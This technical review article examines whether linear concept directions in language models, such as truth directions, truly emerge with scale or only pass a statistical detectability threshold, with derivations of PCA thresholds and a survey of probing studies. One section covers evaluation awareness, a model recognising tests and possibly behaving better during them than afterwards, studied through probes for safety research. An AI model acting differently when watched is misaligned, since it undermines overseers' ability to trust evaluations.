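# Signal detectability thresholds and the apparent emergence of linear concept directions

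## What does it mean for a concept direction to appear with scale?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. A concept direction is a direction along which inputs with the concept and inputs without it differ on average. Researchers have reported such directions for many concepts, including grammaticality, sentiment and the truth of a statement. Some show up clearly in large models but faintly or not at all in small ones, and researchers often describe them as emerging with scale. Every statistical method misses signals that are too weak for the number of samples and dimensions, and the weakest signal a method can detect under given conditions is its detectability threshold. A direction that seems to emerge with scale may therefore be absent from smaller models, or it may be present in them but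 below that threshold.

### Activations, directions and probes

A model given the sentence "The city of Baghdad is in China." splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, each token position has an activation, a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size. This is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B, one of the models that *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) searched for concepts such as ambition and envy, and 5,376 for Gemma-4-31B, which *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied.

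The Baghdad sentence comes from the cities dataset in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). The dataset uses the template "The city of [city] is in [country]." and has one true and one false statement for each city. Marks and Tegmark drew the false countries in proportion to how often each country appears in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" would be no more likely to be true than any other. They ran the statements through LLaMA-2 models and recorded the activation at the closing full stop, where earlier tests suggested that the model stores information about the whole sentence. This gave them a set of points in d-dimensional space, each labeled true or false.

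There are several ways to look for a truth direction among these points. The simplest is to subtract the average of the false points from the average of the true points, which gives the difference-in-means direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the labelled activations. It assigns a weight to each of the d numbers, adds up the weighted values and predicts "true" if the sum is high enough. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to that, and so on.

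PCA therefore finds truth only if truth is one of the biggest differences between the statements, and other differences are often bigger. When Marks and Tegmark recorded activations at the last word rather than the full stop, the leading components sometimes grouped the statements by that word, so all the "China" sentences fell together whether they were true or false. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a common variant that applies PCA to the differences between paired examples, then uses labels to decide which end of the direction means "present". It also cites evidence that the difference in means often gives a better direction.

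Much of this work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as linear subspaces of their activations. A successful probe only partly supports this hypothesis because, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out, a concept can be readable from the activations without affecting the model's predictions.

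### Three results that go by the name of emergence

Sometimes "emergence" means that a concept becomes visible when activations are plotted on their top two principal components. In a large model, true and false statements form separate groups, while in a small one they are mixed together. Clear separation is impressive because PCA doesn't use the labels, but mixing is harder to interpret, since truth might be only the fifth or fiftieth largest source of variation, which the plot wouldn't show.

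Elsewhere the word refers to a probe that predicts labels it has not seen. Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and used the remaining 20% when testing on that same dataset. Holding data back is essential because a linear classifier can almost always fit any labelling, even a random one, once d is at least as large as the number of training examples. In *RAPTOR* (2026), linear classifiers reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, so a perfect fit to the training data means very little. As a further check, Abdelwahab and colleagues train probes on shuffled labels and confirm that accuracy on the real test labels collapses.

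The most demanding usage requires transfer, meaning that a probe trained on one dataset also works on another. Good held-out accuracy does not guarantee transfer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on statements of that kind from layer 4 onward. On negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe almost always ranks the false statement higher.

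A weak signal cannot produce that result, because noise pushes a score toward 0.5 and only a strong signal of the wrong kind pushes it to 0. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such a signal could be "close association", the sense in which Beijing and China go together. Closely associated pairs make statements in the cities dataset true, but make them false when "not" is inserted.

Researchers still dispute how far truth probes transfer. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that they mostly fail on new tasks and that most pairs of probe directions have a cosine similarity below 0.5. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) extracts two kinds of direction from the same models, some that work in every domain tested and others specific to one domain, and notes that training on single datasets does not naturally separate them. For detectability, this means that a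 shortage of samples can explain a muddled PCA plot or a probe that scores near chance, but is a poor explanation for a probe that does very well on one dataset and reverses on the next.

### Model size and training time

"With scale" is ambiguous as well. It can mean across finished models of different sizes, or over the course of one model's training, which researchers study through saved copies called checkpoints. A direction could form late in training in models of every size, or early in large models and never in small ones.

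A concept direction that appears abruptly during training also need not appear abruptly as models get larger. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on artificial facts. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500, and did so quite suddenly. They then probed checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on ordinary text, for whether the statements in its context were true. The probe's AUROC rose gradually from 0.38 before training to 0.83 at the end. The number of parameters was fixed in both experiments, so neither curve is evidence about model size.

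### Two clouds of points

Calculating when a signal is detectable requires a simple model. Suppose the true statements form one cloud of points and the false statements form another of equal size. Each point is its cloud's mean plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every direction. We use that standard deviation as the unit of length and call the distance between the two means Δ. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) analysed exactly this model.

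Seen from the midpoint, each mean lies Δ/2 away, one on either side. The concept therefore adds a variance of (Δ/2)² along the line that joins them. This quantity is the signal strength:

ℓ = Δ²/4

If the true direction is known, the best classifier of any kind in the two-cloud model projects each point onto it and cuts halfway between the means. It misclassifies a point only if noise along that direction carries the point more than Δ/2 = √ℓ toward the other mean. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(√ℓ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The accuracy is 54% at a signal strength of 0.01, 69% at 0.25, 84% at 1 and 98% at 4.

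The hidden size d does not appear in that formula, because the formula assumes that the direction is already known. In practice a researcher has to estimate it from n samples, and the noise has d dimensions in which to lead the estimate astray. With d = 4,096, two true statements typically lie about 90 units apart from noise alone, while at ℓ = 1 the means of the two clouds are 2 units apart. What matters is how many dimensions there are for each sample, the aspect ratio:

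γ = d/n

Abdelwahab and colleagues had roughly 8,300 training examples for their ambition probe on Llama-3-8B, which gives γ ≈ 0.5. Sion's final probe had 3,480 examples and 5,376 dimensions, so γ ≈ 1.5. Larger models usually have larger hidden sizes, so a researcher who reuses the same statements on larger models usually raises γ. If a direction still becomes easier to find, its signal must have grown enough to offset the increase in γ.

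Assuming equal noise in every direction is a useful simplification, but it is false. Statements about cities also differ in which city and country they mention, and those differences spread the activations much further along some directions than others.

### Three readings of the same observation

If a truth direction is easy to find in a large model but the same analysis finds nothing in a small one, the small model may have no such direction. Larger models may form one because they compute something that the small one does not. Marks and Tegmark interpret their PCA plots this way. They write that small models represent "surface-level characteristics of their inputs", while larger ones represent more abstract concepts. In LLaMA-2-7B, the smallest model they tested, statements comparing two numbers clustered by features such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The plots show that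 such surface features dominated the variation, but a plot of two components cannot show whether the model also had a weaker truth direction.

The direction might instead exist at every model size, with its strength ℓ rising gradually until the method in use can detect it. In that case, the small model falls below a measurement threshold set by the researcher's sample of activations from the finished model. For PCA in the two-cloud model, this is the BBP threshold, ℓ = √γ, named after the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. With four dimensions per sample, a concept of strength 1 falls below it. The PCA plot would show no sign of the concept, although someone who knew the direction could classify 84% of statements correctly. Lelarge and Miolane found that when the clouds overlap this heavily, learning without labels fails but learning with labels still works, so whether a direction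 is detectable depends on the method.

The threshold may also lie in the model's own training. A learning threshold depends on the model's training data, capacity or training time, and below it the model does not form the direction. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example in which PCA on a finite set of unlabelled data stands in for pretraining. If the signal is too weak for that dataset, the leading components carry essentially no information about the true direction, and a representation built from a few of them leaves it out. The threshold follows the same BBP formula, but n is now the number of examples the model learned from. Language models do not learn by PCA, so the example shows that such a threshold is possible, not that one operates in, say, LLaMA-2. If one does, the direction's sudden appearance is a real change in the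 model, with a more specific cause than size.

These accounts predict different results if the researcher collects ten times as many activations from the small model. A direction hidden by the measurement threshold should start to appear, but one that the model never formed will not, however many statements the researcher adds. Different accounts may be correct for different concepts, even within one model.

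### What a failed probe is evidence of

Probes often fail, particularly in small models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers 25 models and 67 datasets, each testing one grammatical contrast. Probes succeeded on 94.0% of the datasets for Qwen3-14B, but on only nine (13.4%) for Pythia-14m. The 58 failures do not establish that the smaller model lacks those distinctions.

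*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical treatment of probing, calls a probe's failure "poor evidence for the absence" of information, because a more powerful probe might have succeeded. It recommends trying many kinds of probe, and counts the failure of all of them as strong, though defeasible, evidence that the information is absent. This is a reasonable response to the limited power of any one probe, but ten probes trained on the same few hundred activations all face the same shortage of data, so their failures are not independent pieces of evidence.

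The size of the test set also limits what can be detected. At ℓ = 0.01, even the best possible probe is right only 54% of the time. With 100 held-out statements, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the probe would be hard to distinguish from guessing. The test set needs about 600 statements for the 4-point gap above chance to equal two standard errors.

Sion calls the general principle "detection–absence asymmetry": a failed detection is evidence about the instrument and the population tested, and its meaning depends on the instrument's sensitivity and statistical power. In his own experiment, he asked whether Gemma-4-31B, while choosing between two paths through a small network of states, represents the path it does not take. His probe identified the right state in both members of a matched pair of problems 2.0% of the time, against 19.5% for a baseline that used only simple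 text features and the model's choice. Later diagnostics showed that the representations of candidate answers built into the probe could not reliably recover even certain labels printed in the prompt, so the probe's low score does not establish that the model fails to represent the other path.

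## What have probing studies found as models grow?

The idea that truth directions emerge with scale comes largely from Marks and Tegmark, who compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Later studies cover other concepts and model families. Most of their curves rise gradually with model size, and a few are flat or fall. Hardly any study tests enough model sizes to distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual rise, and most have fewer examples than dimensions.

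### Truth in three sizes of LLaMA-2

The sharpest contrast between model sizes comes from statements that compare two numbers. Marks and Tegmark wrote 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y", covering every ordered pair of 45 numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. They plotted the activations for both sets on their top two principal components. In the 7B model, the points clustered by surface features rather than by truth. In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones within each set, but in opposite directions, so true "larger than" statements lay on the same side as false "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true statements separated from false ones along a common direction in both sets.

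The 13B plot shows a different pattern from the 70B plot, rather than a fainter version of the same one. A direction that encodes whether the first number is larger than the second would produce the 13B pattern, because a larger first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. Marks and Tegmark explain such reversals with two features, one that correlates with truth in both datasets and another that correlates with truth in one and falsehood in the other. The plot shows whichever feature varies more. The 13B model could therefore already have a general truth direction that varies too little to show in the plot. If so, the two models differ in which feature varies more.

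Sample size alone cannot explain the sequence. The hidden size is 4,096 in the 7B model and 8,192 in the 70B model, so with 3,960 statements γ rises from about 1.0 to 2.1, and the BBP threshold √γ rises from about 1.0 to 1.4. The truth signal must therefore have grown relative to the other variation, though three sizes cannot show whether it grew steadily or in a jump. Collecting more statements of the same kind is not an option, since the dataset already includes every pair of numbers in the range. Marks and Tegmark kept the range narrow because the sizes of the numbers dominated the top components when the range was wide.

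A similar sequence occurs across the layers of a single model, LLaMA-2-13B. In the early layers, the direction that separates true from false statements about cities is opposite to the direction for their negations. In later layers the two directions are at right angles, and finally they are the same. The number of statements and the hidden size are the same at every layer, so γ is constant and cannot explain the change.

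Plots cover only one of the three senses of emergence, and Marks and Tegmark also tested transfer. They trained probes on the number comparisons and applied them to statements such as "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." In the 13B and 70B models, these probes were right more than 95% of the time, whether they were trained with logistic regression, difference in means, or contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction separating statements of opposite truth value without being told which is true. Averaged over all test sets, transfer was weaker in the 7B model, where difference in means also did worse than the other two methods. That gap closed in the larger models.

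Their third experiment tested whether the directions affect what a model does. They added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how much the model's preference between answering "TRUE" and "FALSE" shifted. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means the model treated the altered statement as confidently as a real statement of the opposite kind. The scores below come from the Spanish translation statements, with the effect on false statements first and on true statements second.

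| Training data | Method | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Number comparisons | Logistic regression | 0.07 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 1.02 |
| Number comparisons | Difference in means | 0.26 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 1.03 |

On the cities data, the difference in means gives a direction with a large effect in the 13B model, and the effect is no larger at 70B. The 13B model therefore already had an influential truth direction, which logistic regression missed on the same activations. With logistic regression alone, truth directions would appear to gain most of their influence between 13B and 70B. On the number comparisons, both methods do show a gain between the two sizes.

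A large effect is still weak evidence that a direction encodes truth specifically. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from the difference in means between texts ending in a likely word and texts ending in an unlikely one. None of these texts were factual statements, yet the direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model. They report no interventions on the 7B model, where evidence about a missing truth direction would matter most.

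### Places, dates and paired facts

With far more data, the same three models give smooth results. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fed them news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks, in six datasets of 19,838 to 39,585 items each. They trained linear regressions to predict each item's location or date from its activation. Even for the 70B model on the smallest dataset, γ is about 0.4, so a shortage of samples matters much less here than in the truth experiments.

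They measured R², the share of the variation in location or date that the probe predicts on held-out names. For places around the world, R² was 0.881 at 7B, 0.896 at 13B and 0.911 at 70B. For headlines, it was 0.564, 0.645 and 0.746. New York City landmarks, many of them obscure, had the lowest scores: 0.219, 0.237 and 0.359. Scores rose at each step on all six datasets, and the probes already had some predictive power on every dataset at 7B. Accuracy also tended to rise with size across six Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The Pythia models did much worse than the LLaMA-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens rather than 2 trillion. If so, an apparent effect of size in a comparison across model families can be an effect of training data.

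Transfer to new countries did not improve in the same way. When Gurnee and Tegmark left a whole country out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on places there, the average error was 0.170 at 7B, 0.156 at 13B and 0.164 at 70B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In their PCA, the first several components grouped the names by type, such as city or natural landmark, so a plot of the top two would have shown little about location even for a model whose probe predicted it well.

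Pairing the statements removes much of that unwanted variation. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." From these he took the dominant direction of the differences within pairs, much like the paired variant of PCA mentioned earlier, which needs labels only to orient the result. With 250 pairs from a dataset of factual claims, the AUROC on held-out pairs rose gradually across three sizes of Qwen2.5:

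| Model | Hidden size | Direction from unlabelled pairs | Labelled probe | Facts the model could complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 38% |

A method that barely uses labels thus detects a truth signal in a model with half a billion parameters, a fourteenth of the size of LLaMA-2-7B, whose plots showed only surface features. The two models were tested on different statements, so this does not prove that LLaMA-2-7B had a hidden truth direction for number comparisons, but it does make the muddled plot much weaker evidence that small models lack one.

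The last column shows how often each model gave the right answer when Vicidomini asked it to complete 200 factual prompts. Another difficulty is that a model may represent truth along a direction and still put many statements on the wrong side because it does not know the facts. Collecting more activations would not correct those errors. Size is also a poor guide across model families. Phi-2, with a hidden size of 2,560, scored 0.694 on the unlabelled direction, below the smallest Qwen model.

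### Semantic roles at controlled sizes

Models in a released family often differ in more than size. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, avoided this by training four models on the same 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text with the same tokenizer. The models had hidden sizes of 128, 256, 512 and 768, with 2, 4, 6 and 8 layers. The concept studied was semantic role, meaning who did what to whom. Given a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?", a model had to mark the words that answer it.

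Griffiths and Musolesi froze the transformer layers, trained a linear readout and scored it by F1, which measures the overlap between the words the readout marked and the correct ones. F1 rose gradually with model size, from 36.4 to 39.6, 43.6 and 44.7, and the smallest gain came between the two largest models. The same readout on untrained transformer layers scored between 24.2 and 26.1, so pretraining added 12 points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest.

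Griffiths and Musolesi also let the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens on entry to the model) adapt to the task, so this readout is not a pure linear probe. As a check, they trained probes on each layer of the unaltered models with 500 examples. These scored between 10% and 26%, depending on the layer and model. In a stricter version of the main test, which froze every embedding except that of a separator token, the benefit of pretraining was statistically significant only in the two largest models. The main scores suggest that this benefit was already growing in the smaller models, where the stricter test may have lacked the power to detect it. Reporting only the stricter test would suggest that semantic roles appear at a hidden size of 512.

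### Does evaluation awareness follow a power law?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for AI safety because a model that recognises a test could behave better during it than afterwards. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that the probe signal for it grows as a power law of model size, across 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. A power law is a smooth curve, so on their account the concept does not appear suddenly at any particular size.

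Chaudhary and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 203 questions with contrasting answers, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?" They then tested these directions on 400 prompts from another dataset to measure transfer. Each model family covers few sizes: five of Gemma-3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama-3.1, and one of GPT-OSS. They left Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, out of the main analysis because of anomalous patterns, which they linked to reports that benchmark data had leaked into Qwen's training.

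Their score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. AUROCs of 0.2 and 0.8 get the same score, so it cannot show whether a direction has reversed. The score also exceeds zero when there is no signal. With 200 prompts of each kind, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.03, and the best of 30 independent layers would typically score about 0.07. Real layers resemble their neighbours, which reduces this bias. The bias is too small to produce a strong trend, but it can make a weak signal in a small model look real.

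Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, applied nearly the same procedure to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Neither the Qwen nor the Gemma series follows a rising power law. In Qwen the peak AUROC was 0.711 at 0.5B, 0.791 at 1.5B and 0.792 at 3B. It then fell to 0.690 at 7B before reaching 0.754 at 14B and 0.730 at 32B. The drop at 7B is about three standard errors, but the recovery at 14B is less than two, so the later changes may be noise. In Gemma 2 the peak fell with each increase in size: the 2B model reached 0.756, the 9B model 0.660 and the 27B model only 0.586. The 1B Llama model had the highest score of any model, 0.873.

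Gemma's decline need not mean that the signal weakened. The hidden size grows from 2,304 in the 2B model to 3,584 in the 9B model while the training set stays at 203 pairs, so γ rises. A higher γ makes the estimated direction noisier, which would cause some decline even if the signal's strength stayed constant.

Manek also found that the best layer came earlier in larger models. In Qwen, it was about 96% of the way through the 1.5B and 3B models, 56% through the 7B model, and only 2% to 3% through the two largest. In Gemma, it moved from 98% at 9B to 30% at 27B. Comparing models at one fixed relative depth could therefore make a signal seem to appear or vanish when it had only moved to a different layer. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen part of this pattern in the Qwen models they set aside, where the smaller models peaked in late layers and the 32B model peaked at layer 2.

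The best score in the 14B model comes at a depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers. Manek recorded activations at the input to each layer, and the input to the first layer consists only of token embeddings, which the model has not yet combined. If the numbering is as Manek describes, the score reflects which words the prompts contain, and the direction itself comes from the embeddings of the answer tokens. This would be a simpler explanation than Manek's cautious suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier.

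Probe scores also did not correspond to how accurately the models answered when asked directly whether each prompt was a test. Qwen 3B was right 47.5% of the time despite having the best probe AUROC in its family, while Gemma 2B was right 77% of the time with a lower AUROC than Qwen 3B.

### A division by hidden size in Pythia

A study without concept labels found the sharpest division by model size. Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, examined seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, plus three models from other families. A language model's final matrix, called the unembedding matrix, converts the last activation into a score for every possible next token. Xu tested whether the distances between activations at a given layer align more closely with the directions this matrix uses than with random sets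 of the same number of directions.

All the models showed such alignment at intermediate layers. At late layers, those with a hidden size of 1,024 or less lost it during training, while those with 2,048 or more kept it. No Pythia model has a hidden size between those two values, so a gradual change between them would look the same as a threshold.

Xu also found that the small models still had the alignment, but a few dominant directions masked it. These had moved away from the directions the unembedding reads, and removing them restored the alignment. The small models thus differ from the large ones in how much of their variation these few directions account for, which is a much smaller difference than lacking the structure altogether. Xu has since replaced the preprint with a paper on a narrower question, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for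 Next-Token Prediction* (2026). Its main result concerns the directions that the unembedding amplifies least, and it holds in all ten models, regardless of size.

### Limits that larger models share

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds that truth directions in larger models transfer no better to harder statements, at least between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The harder statements require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Transfer should have improved if truth directions became general with scale. The paper covers two sizes of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3, with hidden sizes from 2,304 to 4,096.

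In the 8B Llama model, a probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out examples. A probe trained on two-city versions reached only 0.57 on the five-city statements. The activations therefore contained a usable signal, but the direction learned from the easier task captured little of it. Performance on the counting task itself dropped from nearly 1.0 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, then changed little as more cities were added. Transfer to the harder counting tasks was poor in all four models.

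The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. Probes worked well for equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", but correct and incorrect equations increasingly overlapped when there were two or three operations. The study attributes this to the number of steps the model must perform. But each arithmetic probe had only 700 training examples, which gives γ ≈ 5.9 in the 8B model. A weak signal for the longer equations would be hard to distinguish from none with so few examples per dimension.

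### How many sizes, and how many examples?

Results from two or three model sizes cannot show whether a change is abrupt. Of the studies above, Xu tested the most models from one family, with seven Pythia models, followed by Gurnee and Tegmark with six Pythia models and Manek with six Qwen models. *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) covered more, recording activations for about 26,000 exam questions in all ten Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters.

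Having fewer examples (n) than dimensions (d) is just as common. Of the seven studies below that used labelled examples or pairs, only Gurnee and Tegmark's has n greater than d throughout. In Griffiths and Musolesi's layer probes, n falls below d in the two larger models. In the other five studies, n is below d at every model size for the truth or evaluation-awareness probes. Each study kept n roughly fixed while d grew, so γ changed with model size, and none set out to vary n within one model.

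| Study | Sizes compared | Hidden size d | Examples n | Method | Change with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | 3 | 4,096–8,192 | 3,960 number comparisons | PCA; linear probes | Different pattern in each plot; better transfer from 13B |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | 3 LLaMA-2, 6 Pythia | 4,096–8,192 (LLaMA-2) | 19,838–39,585 | Linear regression | Gradual rise; little change on held-out countries |
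| Vicidomini | 3 Qwen2.5, 2 Llama 3.2 | 896–3,072 | 250 pairs | Dominant direction of pair differences; labelled probe | Gradual rise within each family |
| Griffiths and Musolesi | 4 | 128–768 | 500 for the layer probes | Linear readout from frozen layers | Gradual rise that flattens |
| Chaudhary and colleagues | 1–5 per family | 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B | 203 questions | Difference in means | Smooth rise, with Qwen left out |
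| Manek | 6 Qwen 2.5, 3 Gemma 2, 2 Llama 3.2 | 896 in Qwen 0.5B; 3,584 in Gemma 9B | 203 pairs | Difference in means | Uneven in Qwen; falling in Gemma |
| Xu | 7 Pythia | 1,024 or less against 2,048 or more | No labelled examples | Alignment of distances with the unembedding | Division between two neighbouring sizes |
| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | 2 per family | 2,304–4,096 | 700–1,400 | Logistic regression | Same limits at every size |

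## When can a direction be found without labels?

PCA starts from the sample covariance matrix, a d × d table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across the n activations. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. A concept direction can stand out in PCA only if it produces a larger eigenvalue than noise does. Noise produces large eigenvalues when n is smaller than d, as it was in most of the probing studies above.

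### The eigenvalues of pure noise

Suppose first that there is no concept, and every activation is noise with variance 1 in every direction. All d eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix then equal 1, but the sample eigenvalues are much more spread out. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew ten samples of ten-dimensional noise and got eigenvalues from 0.003 to 3.07.

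More samples reduce the spread only if n grows faster than d. If both grow while γ = d/n stays fixed, the eigenvalues settle into a range called the bulk:

(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)²

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the density of the eigenvalues at a point x in this range as √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), where a and b are the ends of the range. When γ exceeds 1, a fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues are also exactly zero, because n points span at most n dimensions.

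With 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions, γ is about 4.1. About 3,096 eigenvalues are zero, and the other 1,000 lie between 1.05 and 9.14, so they all exceed the true variance of 1. Part of the reason is that the total variance of about 4,096 is spread over only 1,000 directions, an average of 4.1 each.

The rest of the spread arises because PCA chooses its directions after seeing the data. Along a direction fixed in advance, the variance of 1,000 noise values would be within several percent of 1. But each of the 4,096 coordinates correlates slightly by chance with any pattern over the samples, such as +1 for an arbitrary half of the statements and −1 for the other half. A direction that adds up these small correlations follows the pattern with a variance of about γ, so the two halves look separated along it. PCA in effect searches over every possible pattern. At most, the standard deviation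 of 1 from ordinary variation and the √γ from chance correlations add, so the top of the bulk is (1 + √γ)².

### Adding a concept

Now let half the activations have the concept, as in the two-cloud model. The true variance along the concept direction becomes 1 + ℓ, and it stays at 1 in every other direction. Johnstone proposed models of this kind, with equal noise plus a few stronger directions, and called them spiked. What PCA finds as d and n grow depends on how ℓ compares with √γ:

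| | Top eigenvalue | Overlap of the top component with the concept direction |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ ≤ √γ | (1 + √γ)² | 0 |
| ℓ > √γ | (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ) | (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ) |

When ℓ is below the BBP threshold of √γ, the top eigenvalue is at the edge of the bulk, exactly where it would be if there were no concept, and the top component points in an essentially random direction. When ℓ is above the threshold, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk and its component begins to line up with the concept.

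Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, proved both formulas without assuming a Gaussian signal. The proof needs only a signal with mean zero, variance one and a finite fourth moment. A concept present in half the statements meets those conditions.

When several concepts are at right angles to one another, each one that passes the threshold has its own outlier, and PCA lists them in order of strength. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, simulated 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions, with two spikes of strengths 2 and 3. The threshold for these dimensions and sample size is 1.41. The formula predicts outliers at 6 and 6.67. They appeared at 5.85 and 6.40 in one simulated dataset, and at 6.01 and 6.73 in a second dataset built from variables that take only the values −1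 and 1.

### Why the threshold is √γ

At the threshold, the concept direction has far less variance than the noisiest direction in the sample. In the example with γ ≈ 4.1, its variance is 1 + √γ ≈ 3.0, while the bulk reaches 9.1. PCA can still reach a comparable variance by tilting the concept direction toward noise directions that happen to correlate with the concept in this sample, since each tilt adds variance.

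Nadler showed that linear algebra is enough to derive the result. Such a derivation begins by rotating the axes so that the first one is the concept direction. The variance along that axis is close to 1 + ℓ. The other axes contain only noise, with sample covariance matrix M. The true covariance between the first axis and each of the others is zero, but the sample covariances, which form a vector b, differ slightly from zero by chance. The entries of b shrink as n grows, but there are about d of them, so the squared length of b stays near γ(1 + ℓ).

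Write the component PCA is looking for as (1, w), where w is the tilt into the noise. For this to be an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, two equations must hold:

λ = 1 + ℓ + b·w

w = (λ − M)⁻¹ b

Substituting the second into the first leaves one equation for λ. The chance covariances are larger in directions where the noise happens to vary more. On average, the squared entry of b along a noise direction with eigenvalue x is (1 + ℓ)x/n. Adding these up gives

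λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + T(λ))

where T(λ) is γ times the average of x/(λ − x) over all the noise eigenvalues.

An outlier is a solution with λ above the bulk. As λ rises from the edge of the bulk, the left side grows and the right side falls, so they can meet only if the right side starts out larger. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives T = √γ at the edge, so the condition is

(1 + ℓ)(1 + √γ) > (1 + √γ)²

which simplifies to ℓ > √γ. Solving for λ gives the formula in the table. The squared length of the tilt comes out as γ(1 + ℓ)/(ℓ² − γ), and the overlap is 1 divided by 1 plus that length. As ℓ falls toward √γ the tilt grows without limit, until the component is almost entirely noise.

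### A concept that is readable but invisible

A concept that an ideal linear classifier identifies with 90% accuracy has strength ℓ ≈ 1.64, from the formula Φ(√ℓ). With 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions, the threshold √(d/n) is 2.02, so PCA does not find the concept. The condition ℓ > √(d/n) is equivalent to n > d/ℓ², so the concept starts to appear at about 1,520 activations. The next table gives theoretical values for larger samples. Its last column shows how accurately a classifier labels new statements if it uses the top component and cuts halfway between the two classes.

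| Activations | Threshold √γ | Edge of the bulk | Outlier | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.02 | 9.14 | none | 0 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 5.91 | 5.94 | 0.11 | 66% |
| 4,000 | 1.01 | 4.05 | 4.29 | 0.38 | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | 2.69 | 3.30 | 0.68 | 85% |
| 40,000 | 0.32 | 1.74 | 2.81 | 0.91 | 89% |

Even after the threshold is crossed, the estimated direction is still poor at 2,000 activations, and the classifier needs tens of thousands to come close to its ceiling of 90%. The outlier also overstates the variance along the concept direction, which is actually 2.64 throughout. Johnstone and Paul (2018), in *PCA in High Dimensions*, list this upward bias among the most notable problems with PCA when d is comparable to n.

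Weak concepts take many more activations to find, because the required n is proportional to 1/ℓ², so halving ℓ quadruples it. Rare concepts also need more activations. If a fraction p of the statements have the concept, it adds a variance of p(1 − p)Δ², where Δ is still the distance between the two means. If the two clouds in the example stay where they are but only one statement in ten has the concept, ℓ drops from 1.64 to 0.59, and PCA needs about 11,700 activations before the concept begins to appear.

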